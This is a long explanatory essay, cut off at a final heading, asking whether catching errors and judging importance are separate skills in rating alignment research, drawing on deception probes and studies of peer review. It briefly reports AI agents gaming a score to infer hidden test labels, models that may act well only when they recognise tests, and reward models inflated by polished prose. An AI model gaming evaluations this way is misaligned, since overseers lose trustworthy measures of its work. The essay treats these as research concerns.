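# Error-catching skill and research taste as separate parts of the ability to evaluate alignment research

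## What raters of alignment research are asked to judge

Evaluative expertise is the ability to tell good research from bad, whoever produced it. Journals use it to choose papers, and funders use it to choose projects. AI alignment is the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend and to notice when they do not. The companies that build advanced AI now want AI systems to do alignment research, and to train a system for that work, someone with this expertise must first judge which of its attempts were good.

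The reasons given for automation are practical. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, a 2026 project at the AI company Anthropic, Wen, Qiu and colleagues say they have far more exciting research directions than people to pursue them. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), a study of how well AI models judge safety research proposals, adds that automation might become necessary if AI systems speed up AI development so much that people can't deal with the risks in time.

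Progress on some alignment problems can be scored. Wen and colleagues had nine agents running Anthropic's Claude work on training a strong model with only a weaker model's supervision. They measured success as the share of the performance gap recovered. A score of 0 means the strong model does no better than its weak teacher, and 1 means it matches a copy trained on correct answers. The agents reached 0.97 within five days, while two of the researchers had reached 0.23 after a week of tuning earlier methods. The agents also found ways to cheat that none of the researchers had predicted, such as changing one answer at a time and watching the score to work out the hidden test labels.

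Most alignment research has no such number, as Wen and colleagues themselves point out. Baig and colleagues give detecting deception as an example, because it depends on attributing beliefs and intentions to a model. They conclude that human judgment has to serve as the ground truth on the questions that are hardest to verify.

In *TIGER*, Gu, Lin and colleagues (2026) turned such judgments into a form a machine can learn from, using research ideas from many fields. Two PhD researchers each rated 2,000 machine-written ideas on a scale from −2 to 2. For each researcher, the team trained a reward model, a language model that predicts the rating that researcher would give an idea. They then froze the reward model and used it to score new ideas from a smaller model, which wrote eight for each request. They adjusted the smaller model so that ideas scoring above the rest of their group became more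 likely. The score used for this training, called the reward signal, was *R* = *s* − *p*, where *s* is the predicted rating and *p* is the sum of penalties for faults such as invented gaps in the literature or a method that does not fit its question. Most of the penalties came from a separate AI judge. The team included them because a model trained against an imperfect reward model can raise its score without improving its ideas, for instance by polishing the prose or describing experiments that nobody ran. The two researchers preferred the trained model's ideas to those of GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, in 19 and 17 of 30 pairs, a small margin for so few comparisons.

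Other teams train on comparisons instead of grades. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) describes using the Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula for paired choices, to build a reward model from scientists' ratings of AI-written hypotheses. The reward model assigns each hypothesis a number *r*, and the probability that a scientist prefers *a* to *b* is 1/(1 + e^(−(*r*(*a*) − *r*(*b*)))). Training adjusts the numbers until these probabilities fit the scientists' choices.

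With either method, the reward model learns only from the ratings, so the trained system isn't penalized for flaws that the raters overlook and is rewarded for following fashions that they share. Some papers use substitutes for expert ratings. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) uses the preferences of the research community, which Gu and colleagues describe as based on citations. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) uses grading rubrics that a model extracts from existing documents, partly because expert curation is so expensive. Alignment also has few senior raters, so it matters exactly what their ratings reflect.

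### A probe for deception

Suppose a team submits a paper reporting that a probe detects deception in a language model with 95% accuracy. A probe is a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes on the way to its output. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual method. Researchers take a factual statement, for example about the blue whale, and place it once after an instruction to pretend to be an honest person and once after an instruction to pretend to be a deceptive one. They record the activations at each word or word fragment of the statement, leaving out the last five so that the classifier cannot rely on whether the finished sentence is true. They then fit the classifier to predict which instruction the model was given.

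Two raters read the paper. One checks the data and finds that many test prompts are near-duplicates of training prompts. The probe may have memorised them, in which case the 95% doesn't show how well it would do on new prompts. The other rater accepts the number but objects that studying a model that was told to lie teaches us little about the deception that matters, in which a model misleads its developers for its own ends.

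Machine learning researchers call the duplicates problem data leakage, and it is very common. In a 2023 audit of published work, Kapoor and Narayanan found that leakage had invalidated the results of 294 papers across 17 fields. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026) reports that their running survey has since grown to 648 papers in 30 fields. To find the duplicates, a rater needs patience and some knowledge of how such experiments go wrong, but no opinion about what deception is. Error-catching skill is the ability to find flaws like this, which leave a piece of work's conclusions unsupported by its own methods, data or reasoning.

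The complaint about instructed lying is different, because the rater could have made it on reading the proposal, before anyone trained a probe. It concerns the framing, which covers what the study measures, what that measurement stands for, and why the answer would matter. Research taste, as the term is used here, is the ability to judge which questions, framings and directions are worth pursuing before the results are known. Other definitions are looser. LessWrong, a forum where much alignment research first appears, has a page on *Research Taste* that defines it as the intuition that guides researchers towards productive lines of inquiry, and *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* includes the ability to propose ideas as well as to judge them. It is better to leave proposing out of the definition, because plenty of people can recognise a good question without being able to think of one.

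The two objections are logically independent. If accuracy stayed at 95% after the duplicates were removed, the study would still be about lying on instruction. If the study had used a model that deceives unprompted, duplicates would have undermined that result just as much. The two skills may still not be separate in people. A rater who is good at one may nearly always be good at the other, because both draw on intelligence, care and knowledge of the field. Only data on actual raters can settle whether this is so.

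### When a measure misses its target

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) supports the complaint about instructed lying. It argues that it is unclear whether a model playing a deceptive character intends to deceive anyone. It also distinguishes strategic deception from conditioned responses. For example, a model trained to give wrong answers whenever the user's name is Alice is probably not trying to get Alice to believe anything in particular.

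Experiments partly support the complaint. Natarajan and colleagues measured probes by AUC, the probability that a probe ranks a deceptive reply above an honest one, where 0.5 is chance. Probes trained and tested on the same kind of deception scored at least 0.993 on nine of ten datasets. The standard probe, trained on instructions like those above, scored 0.374 on a dataset where models lie under pressure. Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, found a smaller gap in a single model, Llama-3.1-70B. Probes trained on instructed deception reached at best 89% balanced accuracy on spontaneous deception, against 93% for probes trained on spontaneous deception. But they did badly when they also had to name the type of deception, and identified only 16% of spontaneous fabrications. A rater who dismissed all work on instructed lying would be going further than these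 results support.

The complaint about instructed lying concerns what psychologists call construct validity. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) explains that a score's construct is the attribute it is meant to measure, and that a score that no longer tracks its construct has lost construct validity. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) finds the problem especially acute in safety work, where researchers turn an abstract idea into a set of test prompts and then turn the model's answers into a number, which makes the number a proxy for a proxy. Kapoor and Narayanan's list of leakage types, as given in *On the Evaluation Protocol of Gesture Recognition for UAV-based Rescue Operation* (2026), includes duplicates in datasets and a test set "not drawn from the distribution of scientific interest". The second type is very close to the complaint about instructed lying,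 so both objections could count as errors on this standard list, rather than as matters of taste.

Whether the paper contains an error by the definition above depends on how much it claims. If the abstract claims that the probe detects deception, the paper contains an error, because examples of instructed lying do not support that claim. Narrowing the claim to detecting instructed lying removes the error without any change to the experiment. Raters may still doubt whether detecting instructed lying was worth the effort, which is a question of taste.

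Sometimes nobody can establish whether a measure fits the concept it is meant to capture, however the question to raters is worded. Smith and colleagues point out that labeling a reply as strategic deception requires claims about the model's beliefs and goals, and that for current models there may be no definite answer about what those are. In other cases, an experiment confirms a vague doubt by revealing a specific error. Natarajan and colleagues review earlier work which found that deception probes often flag fiction writing and role-play as deceptive, so the probes may be detecting the difference between factual and creative text. Researchers testing whether error-catching and taste are separate skills have to decide beforehand how to classify such cases, because otherwise the classification will determine the result.

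### Seniority, transfer and the missing paradigm

Seniority means years and standing in a field. Institutions often treat it as evidence of good judgment, but it may not be, so the two need to be measured separately.

Transfer means using a skill learned in one field in another. The duplicates seem like an easy case, because a statistician who has spent a career on medical data has probably met the same mistake there and would know how to look for it. It is harder to see where an outsider would have learned to worry about instructed lying, which depends on knowing how readily language models play a part and which kinds of deception people fear. But some errors are just as specific to the field. An outsider might never think to check whether a probe had detected the truth of the sentence instead of the intention behind it, which is why the recipe drops those last five fragments.

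Judgments of taste are also harder to make in a young field. In *The Route to Normal Science*, a chapter of his 1962 book *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, the historian of science Thomas Kuhn used the word "paradigm" for an achievement that a scientific community accepts as the model for its further work. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn*, a paradigm suggests new puzzles and ways of solving them, and supplies the standard for judging the solutions. Members of a pre-paradigmatic field do not yet share such standards.

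Kuhn's example is the study of electricity in the early eighteenth century, when there were almost as many theories as important experimenters. Almost none of the early accounts mention that bits of chaff drawn to a rubbed glass rod bounce off again. This was electrical repulsion, but it seemed mechanical and so of no interest to electricians. Electricians as a group agreed on which experiments were worth performing only after Benjamin Franklin's theory had won general acceptance. An eminent electrician of 1730 might well have advised a student to ignore the chaff, and eminent colleagues of the same school would have agreed.

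Dovetail, a research group working on the theory of agents, reports on its page *Pre-paradigmatic* that people often describe alignment as pre-paradigmatic, though there is still broad agreement on which problems need a paradigm. If the description is right, agreement among senior raters about importance is weak evidence that they are correct, since they may only belong to the same school. Their agreement about errors should be stronger evidence, because alignment experiments borrow most of their methods from machine learning, where every school counts data leakage as a mistake. But the lack of a paradigm can also weaken error-catching. Kuhn notes that early collections of facts were full of reports that nobody can now confirm, because the collectors seldom had the time or the tools to be critical.

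### What experience could teach

In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein (2009) examined when a professional's intuition deserves trust. Kahneman had spent his career demonstrating the failures of intuitive judgment, and Klein had spent his studying its successes, for example among fire commanders, but they agreed on two conditions. The environment must be regular enough that observable cues reliably predict what happens later, and the person must have had the chance to learn those cues through long practice with rapid, unequivocal feedback.

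Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions, and some can recognise a dangerous infection before the blood test comes back positive. Experts who make long-range political forecasts fail the first condition, and in a study by Philip Tetlock they did no better than untrained newspaper readers. Confidence does not distinguish the two groups, because people feel sure of bad intuitions as well as good ones. Length of service does not distinguish them either, since Kahneman and Klein observe that highly competent and mediocre professionals may have the same amount of experience.

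They also found that a profession can meet the conditions for one of its tasks but not for another. They call this fractionated expertise and consider it the norm. Auditors, for example, may be expert with hard data such as accounts receivable but much weaker at spotting signs of fraud. Raters of research could likewise be expert at one part of their task and much weaker at another.

Raters of the probe paper will get different feedback depending on what they judged. Deleting the duplicates and retraining the probe would show within days whether the 95% holds up. It may take years to find out whether work on instructed lying will help anyone catch a scheming model, and by then the rater will have judged hundreds of other papers. Many judgments of importance are never tested, because a project that nobody funds has no results. Some may even be self-fulfilling. Kahneman and Klein describe an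 early twentieth-century physician who was good at predicting which patients would develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling the patients' tongues with unwashed hands, which spread the disease. Similarly, a senior researcher whose disapproval keeps students away from a topic will see the topic stagnate.

If skill grows where feedback is quick and clear, experience should improve error-catching more than taste, though it may increase confidence in both. This hypothesis can be tested by comparing senior and junior raters. Senior raters should find more flaws, but their judgments of importance should be hardly more accurate. They may agree with each other more about importance than junior raters do, if they learned their judgments from the same teachers.

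Even when feedback on errors exists, it may not reach the rater. A reviewer often doesn't hear what became of an objection, and hears even less about flaws that went unnoticed. Judgments of importance, meanwhile, sometimes contain a claim that can be checked quickly, such as "Probes trained on instructed lying will fail on spontaneous lying", which Luikham tested.

In the weak-to-strong project, the quick check was a score, which let the agents learn within days which methods worked. Wen and colleagues suggest that if taste only means choosing the directions that turn out best, it is debatable whether researchers need taste or just a diversity of attempts. But the agents could not learn from the score whether success on that task would matter elsewhere. When the team tried one of the best methods on a production-scale Anthropic model, the improvement was half a point, which was within the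 noise.

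## How errors are caught and what experience adds

Medical editors have studied their reviewers for decades and found that the average reviewer misses most of the serious errors in a paper. Reviewers with long careers seem to do no better than newcomers. If quick feedback builds skill, this is surprising, because someone can usually check whether an alleged error is real, so experience should make raters better at catching errors.

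### Checking a paper step by step

Before looking for mistakes, a rater has to work out what the paper claims. Del Mar and Hoffmann (2015), in *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials*, recommend a quick first reading that breaks the study into its parts. For a medical trial, these are the patients, the treatment, what it was compared with, and the outcomes measured. The reviewer can then ask whether the design could answer the paper's question.

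The rater might restate the claim about the deception probe as "the probe correctly labels 95% of replies not used in its training as honest or deceptive." Next, the rater lists what must hold for this to be true and worth reporting. The test prompts must really be new, and their labels must be right. A trivial method must score well below 95%. The activations must also differ because of the deception itself, not something that often accompanies it, such as a fictional setting. Authors rarely state conditions like these, so a rater can check every sentence of a paper, find nothing false, and still miss the flaw.

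Then the rater checks each condition against the methods and the data. Checking whether a trivial method would do as well takes a minute. If 95% of the test replies are honest, a program that calls every reply honest also scores 95%. Finding near-duplicates takes longer and requires the prompts, which the authors may not have released. If the paper doesn't contain the answer, Del Mar and Hoffmann advise reviewers to ask the authors through the editor, because an apparently fatal flaw may turn out to be poor reporting.

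The last step is to decide how much a failure matters. Suppose a share *d* of the test prompts are duplicates, and the probe gets every one of them right. Its accuracy on the remaining prompts is then (0.95 − *d*)/(1 − *d*). If a fifth of the prompts are duplicates, that accuracy is about 94%, and the authors need only correct a number. If nine tenths are duplicates, it is 50%, which is no better than tossing a coin when half the replies are deceptive. A rater who finds duplicates therefore needs to count them to judge how serious the flaw is.

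Del Mar and Hoffmann call a flaw major if the authors must resolve it before publication, minor if they may ignore it, and fatal if no revision could save the paper. They admit that journals, editors and reviewers disagree about what is fatal. For example, many journals refuse any trial that wasn't registered before it recruited patients, but some do not. So two raters who agree on every fact about a paper can still give it different scores.

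### What a rater needs to know

Some flaws take more knowledge to notice than others. A competent scientist from almost any field can spot a general flaw, such as a missing control group or a conclusion that goes beyond the data. Del Mar and Hoffmann's examples include analyses that the researchers thought of only after examining their results, which is a problem because they may try many such analyses and publish only the interesting ones. Judging the program that calls every reply honest by its accuracy is also a general flaw, since anyone who has studied medical tests knows that accuracy can mislead when one outcome is rare.

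Catching other flaws, such as the subtler forms of data leakage and weak baselines, requires technical knowledge of machine learning. In the case of a weak baseline, researchers may spend weeks tuning their own method and then compare it with an older method on its default settings, so that the improvement they report comes from the tuning. An outsider is satisfied to see a comparison, but someone who has trained models knows how much the settings matter and checks whether the paper says both methods were tuned equally.

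Other flaws only make sense to someone who knows how the models under study behave. Suppose a team trains a model to stop inserting security holes into its code, and the rate in their tests falls from 20% to 1%. The statistics may be faultless and the test data clean, but if the model can recognise a test, perhaps because the files have artificial names, the training may have taught it to behave well only during tests. A rater has to know that models sometimes recognise tests to raise this objection, and needs some idea of how they do so to suggest a remedy.

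This sorting is based on the knowledge a rater needs, regardless of how serious the flaw is. The categories overlap, because a specialised flaw is often an instance of a general one. For example, people behave differently when they know they are being studied, so a psychologist who had never used a language model might ask whether the model does too, but would be less able to answer than someone who works with models.

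### How many planted errors reviewers find

In a planted-error test, researchers put known flaws into a paper and count how many each reviewer reports. Godlee and colleagues (1998) took a paper that a general medical journal had accepted, introduced eight weaknesses, and sent it to 420 of the journal's reviewers. The 221 who replied commented on two of the weaknesses on average. Knowing who wrote the paper or having to sign their reports did not change this number.

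One group in this trial received the paper in the journal's usual way and did not know that it was a test. Godlee and colleagues give a joint figure for these reviewers and a comparable group who did know, and it is 1.9, much the same as for everyone else. So the low scores probably don't come from reviewers treating the exercise as unimportant. (This is also the kind of control that a psychologist would want for the model that might recognise its tests.)

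Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) describe a larger, later trial at the same journal, the *BMJ*, in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*. They asked 607 reviewers to judge three reports of randomised trials, each with nine major errors and five minor ones. The reviewers found an average of 2.58 major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third. They most often caught biased randomisation, a fault in how a trial assigns patients to treatments. Over 60% of the reviewers who recommended rejecting a paper mentioned it, compared with fewer than 40% of those who did not. Reviewers were especially likely to miss errors about the study's context.

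The reviewers might have caught more errors of context in a paper from their own field. The planted papers were about medical records and communication, which the team chose because they matter in all areas of health care, so many reviewers may have been working outside their specialty. The results therefore don't establish that reviewers find flaws in methods every medical researcher learns, such as randomisation, but miss those that demand knowledge of the subject.

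The counts may also understate what reviewers noticed. In *Effects of training on quality of peer review* (2004), an earlier account of the same trial, Schroter, Black and colleagues suggest that some reviewers stopped looking once they had found enough to condemn a paper. Del Mar and Hoffmann recommend that a reviewer who finds a fatal flaw stop there, describe it, and say that they did not review the rest of the paper.

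The papers were poor enough that reviewers should have recommended rejection, and most did. Among reviewers without training, 76% recommended rejecting the second paper. But a reviewer has nine chances to catch a major error in a paper that contains nine. On the first paper, reviewers reported the average major error about 29% of the time. If that rate also held for better papers, about seven in ten reviewers would miss the error in a paper with only one major error. An AI system trained on these reviewers' ratings might learn to produce papers like that.

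### Whether training helps

The *BMJ* trial mainly tested the effect of training. Schroter and colleagues randomly assigned the reviewers to three groups. One attended a full-day workshop on what editors want and how to appraise a trial, another received the same material to work through at home, and the third received no training. The table gives the average number of major errors, out of nine, that each group then found.

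| | No training | Workshop | Home package |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second paper, two to three months after training | 2.13 | 2.96 | 3.14 |
| Third paper, at the six-month test | 2.71 | 3.18 | 3.37 |

At first, trained reviewers caught almost one more error than untrained reviewers. By the six-month test, the difference had shrunk to about half an error, and it was no longer statistically significant after the team adjusted for the reviewers' scores before training and for the number of comparisons. The reviewers had expected more from the training, and 81% of those at the workshop thought their reviews would improve.

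Cochrane's *What are the benefits of training peer reviewers?*, a 2023 review of ten randomised trials, is slightly more favourable to training. It concludes, with low certainty, that training may improve error detection a little, from 2.7 errors out of nine to 3.25. But the estimate comes from one trial with 418 reviewers, and its numbers match those in the third paper at the *BMJ* so closely that it is almost certainly the same trial, so this is hardly independent support. The two accounts seem to disagree only about whether to count a difference of half an error as real.

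Training had a more lasting effect on verdicts. At the six-month test, 91% of the reviewers who had worked through the package recommended rejection, against 74% of the untrained reviewers. But every paper in the trial deserved rejection, so a reviewer who rejected everything would have had a perfect record. The team would have had to include some sound papers to find out whether training makes reviewers more discerning or only harsher.

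For flaws that somebody has already listed, a checklist seems to help much more than a day of teaching. *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers* (Chauvin, Ravaud and colleagues, 2019) reports a study of 119 junior researchers who had never reviewed a randomised trial. After an online training module, each spent up to half an hour on one manuscript, using a tool that breaks a standard reporting checklist into yes-or-no questions. The novices identified 86% of the incompletely reported items, while the journals' own reviewers had identified 20%, even with all the reviews of each manuscript combined. The novices also compared each paper's main outcome with the one in the public trial register, and caught 61% of the cases in which the authors had switched it, compared with 11% for the journals' reviewers.

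The comparison is a little unfair, because the journals' reviewers were doing a general review and the novices had only this one task. The novices also raised more false alarms, flagging 39% of the items that had no problem, against 23% for the journals' reviewers. And an incomplete report doesn't always mean the study was flawed. Still, comparing a paper with a register requires no particular insight, and most experienced reviewers either hadn't done it or hadn't thought the result worth mentioning.

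### Seniority and the quality of reviews

The planted-error trials tested blinding, signing and training. Most of the evidence on the effects of seniority comes from the scores that editors give to reviews, which measure more than error-catching. Callaham and colleagues (1998) had 124 reviewers judge a fictitious manuscript with known flaws, and compared the number of flaws each one reported with the average editor score for that person's real reviews. Highly rated reviewers reported twice as many flaws as poorly rated ones, but the correlation was 0.53, so the number of flaws reported accounts for only about 28% of the variation in average scores.

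Some of the remaining variation is noise. In the *BMJ* trial, agreement between two people counting the errors a review caught was 0.91, where 1 is perfect, but agreement between two editors scoring the review's overall quality was only 0.65. The rest presumably reflects other things editors value. The *BMJ*'s scoring form covered how constructive a review was and how well the reviewer backed up each comment. Del Mar and Hoffmann describe a survey in which reviewers of medical trials put evaluating the risk of bias among their most important tasks. Editors ranked it much lower and mainly wanted to know whether the reviewer recommended publication and whether the topic was important. An editor's score may therefore include some credit for taste.

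Such scores do not favour senior reviewers, as they should if those reviewers had better taste or were merely more courteous. Callaham and Tercier (2007), in *The Relationship of Previous Training and Experience of Journal Peer Reviewers*, studied 306 reviewers at *Annals of Emergency Medicine*, who had written 2,856 reviews in four years. The reviewers were on average nearly 16 years past the end of their medical training. Neither academic rank, nor formal training in critical appraisal, nor having led a funded project predicted better reviews. Working at a university hospital did, and in some comparisons so did having judged grant applications or sat on an editorial board. Reviewers who had served on an ethics board wrote slightly worse reviews, and there is no good explanation for this.

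All these effects were small. Even with every characteristic included, the model's AUC was 0.52 for distinguishing acceptable from unacceptable reviews and 0.53 for distinguishing excellent from satisfactory ones, where 0.5 is chance. One reason may be that the journal stops using reviewers who regularly get low scores, so those in the study were more alike than reviewers in general. Only 189 of the 2,856 reviews were unsatisfactory. Experience might account for some of the difference between complete beginners and the worst reviewers the journal would keep, but the study could not have detected this.

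Where age made a difference, younger reviewers did better. Reviewers less than ten years out of training did somewhat better before adjustment for other characteristics. Callaham and Tercier also summarise four earlier studies, several of which had similar findings. In one, Black and colleagues (1998) looked at reviews of 420 manuscripts at the *BMJ* and found that better reviewers tended to be under 40 and trained in epidemiology or statistics, though these characteristics explained only 2% of the variation in quality. In the oldest study, high-ranking reviewers with a reputation as leaders in their field had the lowest proportion of good reviews and most often refused to review.

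Michael Callaham and Charles McCulloch followed reviewers at *Annals of Emergency Medicine* over 14 years to see whether individuals got worse. Comparing age groups could not have shown this, because older reviewers also trained in a different era. According to Times Higher Education's *Time and experience are no friends of peer review*, 92% of the reviewers deteriorated. The decline was slow, at about 0.04 points a year on a five-point scale according to Science News' *Peer review*. At that rate, a typical reviewer would take more than twelve years to lose the half point that Callaham thought would matter to an editor. Only about one reviewer in a hundred improved notably with practice.

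Guidance from an experienced colleague made no clear difference either. Houry, Green and Callaham (2012), in *Does mentoring new peer reviewers improve review quality?*, randomly assigned new reviewers at the same journal to work alone or with a mentor from the top 5% of its reviewers. For each of the newcomer's first three reviews, mentor and newcomer reviewed the same manuscript and discussed it by email or telephone. The 24 newcomers with mentors later averaged 3.5 out of 5, and the 22 without averaged 3.4. The trial was small, and its margin of error runs from a loss of 0.4 points to a gain of 0.6, so it does not rule out a benefit that editors would notice. The mentoring was also light, averaging 2.6 contacts over the three reviews.

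Houry and colleagues suspect that reviewing is a bad way to learn. Journals give reviewers very little feedback, and it arrives long after they have finished thinking about the paper. This fits Kahneman and Klein's account of how intuitive expertise develops, and it would explain why years of reviewing add so little.

Another explanation is that senior reviewers could find the errors but don't put in the effort. Callaham and Tercier suggest that younger reviewers may be more motivated and have fewer competing obligations. But Black and colleagues found that the time reviewers reported spending did not predict the quality of their reviews. Paying senior alignment researchers to rate papers carefully would achieve little if they lack the skill, but might achieve a good deal if they only lack the time. We can't tell from the medical studies which is the case.

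### Choosing novices by their work

The evidence so far comes from medicine, where reviewers are often practising doctors. Alignment papers more often go to machine learning conferences. For one of these, the 2020 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), Stelmakh, Shah and colleagues recruited students and recent graduates as reviewers, nearly all from five leading American universities (*A Novice-Reviewer Experiment to Address Scarcity of Qualified Reviewers in Large Conferences*, 2020). Most had too little experience to qualify as reviewers in the usual ways.

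The team screened the candidates by asking each to review one unpublished paper, and 134 did. The papers' authors and the researchers running the experiment judged the reviews without knowing the candidates' publication or reviewing records. The team invited only the 52 candidates whose reviews everyone considered excellent. At the conference, the senior researchers who oversaw the reviewing scored each review from 1 to 3 without knowing which reviewers were in the experiment. The novices averaged 2.26. Reviewers the conference had invited, mostly for their experience or past performance, averaged 2.11, and a more junior group who had volunteered averaged 2.02. Regular reviewers from the same five universities as the novices also averaged 2.11, so the novices' advantage doesn't come only from attending good universities.

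These numbers are weak evidence about novices in general, since the 52 were the best of 134. They also had a lighter load, with three papers each against an average of 5.4 for the regular reviewers, and their papers matched their interests more closely. They could ask a senior researcher questions, and the organisers asked them to fix common problems in their first drafts, such as commenting on the authors instead of the paper. Their reviews were about two thirds longer than usual, and Stelmakh and colleagues warn that the people scoring them may have mistaken length for quality. First-time reviewers may also try harder. At NeurIPS, another large conference that year, newcomers seem to have written better reviews than people who had reviewed for major conferences before.

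The selection round may be more informative than the final scores. Of the candidates who handed in a review, 36% had reviewed papers before, compared with 37% of the 52 winners. Similarly, 72% of the candidates and 77% of the winners had published. Choosing novices by their CVs would have worked hardly better than choosing them at random, while a single trial review picked out people who went on to do well. The candidates were all near the start of their careers, so this doesn't show that twenty years of experience makes no difference. Among the regular reviewers, the more senior group did slightly better than the junior volunteers.

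As in the medical studies, each score covered a whole review. Nobody planted errors in the ICML papers, and the conference let each senior researcher decide what made a review good. Stelmakh and colleagues think junior reviewers might be best used to check technical details such as proofs, and senior reviewers to assess the broader picture, but the experiment did not test this.

### Checking work from another field

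Transfer is easier to study outside peer review, because companies also pay people to look for errors. Before programmers write a large program, someone usually lists what it must do, and inspectors check this list of requirements for mistakes and omissions. Carver, Nagappan and Page (2008), in *The Impact of Educational Background on the Effectiveness of Requirements Inspections*, ran an experiment with more than 70 professionals at Microsoft. The main result was that inspectors with degrees related to software engineering were less effective than the others. Albayrak and Carver (2014) repeated the experiment with 69 professional developers at three companies in Turkey and found the same result.

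A possible explanation is that people with a software background know what such documents usually mean, so they fill in the sensible reading of a vague requirement without noticing and don't report the gap. The same could happen with an alignment paper that says only "we held out a test set." A machine learning researcher may assume that the team removed the duplicates, as any careful team would, while a statistician from another field might ask. But the inspectors with other degrees also worked in the software industry, so these experiments don't show how a complete outsider would have done.

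Experts read proofs differently from beginners when checking them. Inglis and Alcock (2012), in *Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs*, recorded the eye movements of undergraduates and research mathematicians as they judged whether short proofs were valid. The students spent a larger share of their time on surface features of the argument. The mathematicians moved back and forth between neighbouring lines more often, apparently to work out the unstated reason why one line followed from another. Even so, the mathematicians sometimes disagreed about a proof's validity. Weber (2008), in *How Mathematicians Determine if an Argument Is a Valid Proof*, observed eight mathematicians doing the same task. Besides using logic, they tried out examples and drew on what they knew about the concepts involved, and they read differently depending on the area of mathematics.

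These results are compatible with those from software. A mathematician who finds a gap between two lines of a proof has to know what could fill it, then check whether it does. Someone without the background can see that a step is missing but not whether the omission is harmless. Insiders go wrong when they fill the gap and forget to check. Knowledge of the field therefore seems to help most in listing what must hold for a claim to be true and in judging how serious a failure is. It seems to help less in checking whether those conditions hold, where a fresh and suspicious reader may even have an advantage.

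For alignment research, this suggests that a careful outsider with statistical training could find most of the general flaws. The same person could probably find many of the machine learning flaws with a list like Kapoor and Narayanan's, much as the novices in Chauvin and colleagues' study caught gaps in a kind of paper they had never reviewed. Nobody seems to have tried this with alignment papers. The novices also raised false alarms, which suggests that someone who knows the field would have to check the outsiders' findings.

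Flaws particular to alignment are harder to teach outsiders to catch. Once researchers know that models can recognise tests, they can add a check for it to a list that outsiders can use. But somebody has to notice the problem first, and the models change so quickly that any list will be out of date. No list could have included the ways the agents in the weak-to-strong project cheated, because none of the researchers had predicted them.

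## How research questions are judged and what experience adds

A paper can be free of errors and still not be worth the months it took. To judge whether a research question is worth that time, a rater has to make several smaller judgments, and experience may help with some more than others.

### What a judgment of importance contains

A rater judging the deception probe discussed earlier as a funding proposal might first ask whether the result would change what other people do. If the probe worked, a developer might run it on every new model before release, and if it clearly failed, other teams might stop building probes. If everyone would carry on as before either way, the result matters little, however hard it was to get. The rater therefore has to know who would use the result and what they already believe.

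The project must also be able to produce an answer. The team needs access to the model's activations and enough examples of deception with labels it can defend. If the probe reached 70% accuracy and nobody could tell whether the probe was weak or the labels were wrong, the experiment would not have answered the question.

Someone may have done the work already. A search will find published studies, but teams rarely publish their failures, so a rater who talks to people at other laboratories may know of failed attempts that one who has only read the papers does not. Finally, the problem may be set up wrongly, which is what the rater who complained about instructed lying believed.

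These answers can be combined in a rough formula. Let *a* be the probability that the project gives a clear answer, *c* the probability that such an answer changes what others do, and *n* the probability that nobody else would have supplied it in time. If the change would be worth *V*, the project is worth about *a* × *c* × *n* × *V*, minus its cost. A bad framing mostly lowers *c*. Because the terms are multiplied, raters who agree about almost everything can still reach very different estimates. If two raters differ only on *c*, and one puts it at 0.2 and the other at 0.02, the first will think the project is worth ten times as much before costs.

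Raters soon find out whether a project they approved delivered an answer, so by Kahneman and Klein's conditions, experience should improve their estimates of *a* more than their estimates of *c*. A senior researcher may therefore be good at judging what a team can finish but no better than a junior one at judging whether the answer would matter.

Franzoni, Guerini and Stanaj (2024), in *Expert predictions and errors in research funding decisions*, give an example of the knowledge a rater needs. Applicants claim in a proposal that their method is the best way to solve a hard problem. A rater who doesn't know the method has to take this on trust. One who knows the method but not the field can judge whether it would work, but only a rater who knows both can judge whether other groups are trying something better.

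### Polanyi on scientific merit

In *The Republic of Science*, the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi (1962) grouped the criteria scientists use to make these judgments under plausibility, scientific value and originality. Scientific value depends on how accurate the work is, how much it matters to the rest of science, and how interesting its subject is in itself. Polanyi thought that physics makes up for its dull subject with accuracy and wide theoretical scope, while biology has less of both but a more interesting subject, living things. Originality is the degree of surprise a discovery should cause among scientists. The discovery of Neptune was highly original by this standard, though it had no great importance for the rest of astronomy.

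Plausibility is harder to classify, because scientists can reject work as implausible without finding an error in it. In 1947 Lord Rayleigh, a distinguished physicist, published simple experiments that seemed to show hydrogen atoms passing a surprisingly large amount of energy to a metal wire. If true, this would have been more revolutionary than the discovery of nuclear fission. The physicists Polanyi asked could not fault the experiment, but they did not believe the result or think the experiment worth repeating. They apparently missed nothing by ignoring it. Their decision not to follow up the result was a judgment of taste, which they made without finding the mistake.

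Polanyi's criteria conflict, because work that departs from what scientists already believe scores higher on originality but lower on plausibility and scientific value. Polanyi considered this tension essential to science. Because of it, two good raters who weight the criteria differently may disagree about the proposals that matter most.

Polanyi's list does not include usefulness, and he called the aim of steering science towards the public good "impossible and indeed nonsensical." Alignment researchers, however, mostly choose their questions to help keep AI systems from causing harm. A rater who had learned taste in a science of Polanyi's kind could give high marks to an elegant and surprising study of language models that would not help prevent harm. So taste may transfer badly even between fields with similar methods, if researchers in those fields want different things from their results.

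Polanyi also asked how scientists can share standards when each understands only a tiny part of science. He answered that each can also judge neighbouring fields. An astronomer can judge some physics, a physicist can judge some chemistry, and through a chain of such overlaps the same standards hold from astronomy to medicine. It follows that scientists take most of their opinions about importance from others, so a hundred scientists who agree that a topic matters have not made a hundred independent judgments. Polanyi acknowledged that scientific opinion is sometimes mistaken and may suppress original work for a time, but he thought the risk was justified because it keeps out cranks.

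### Knowing a field by talking to it

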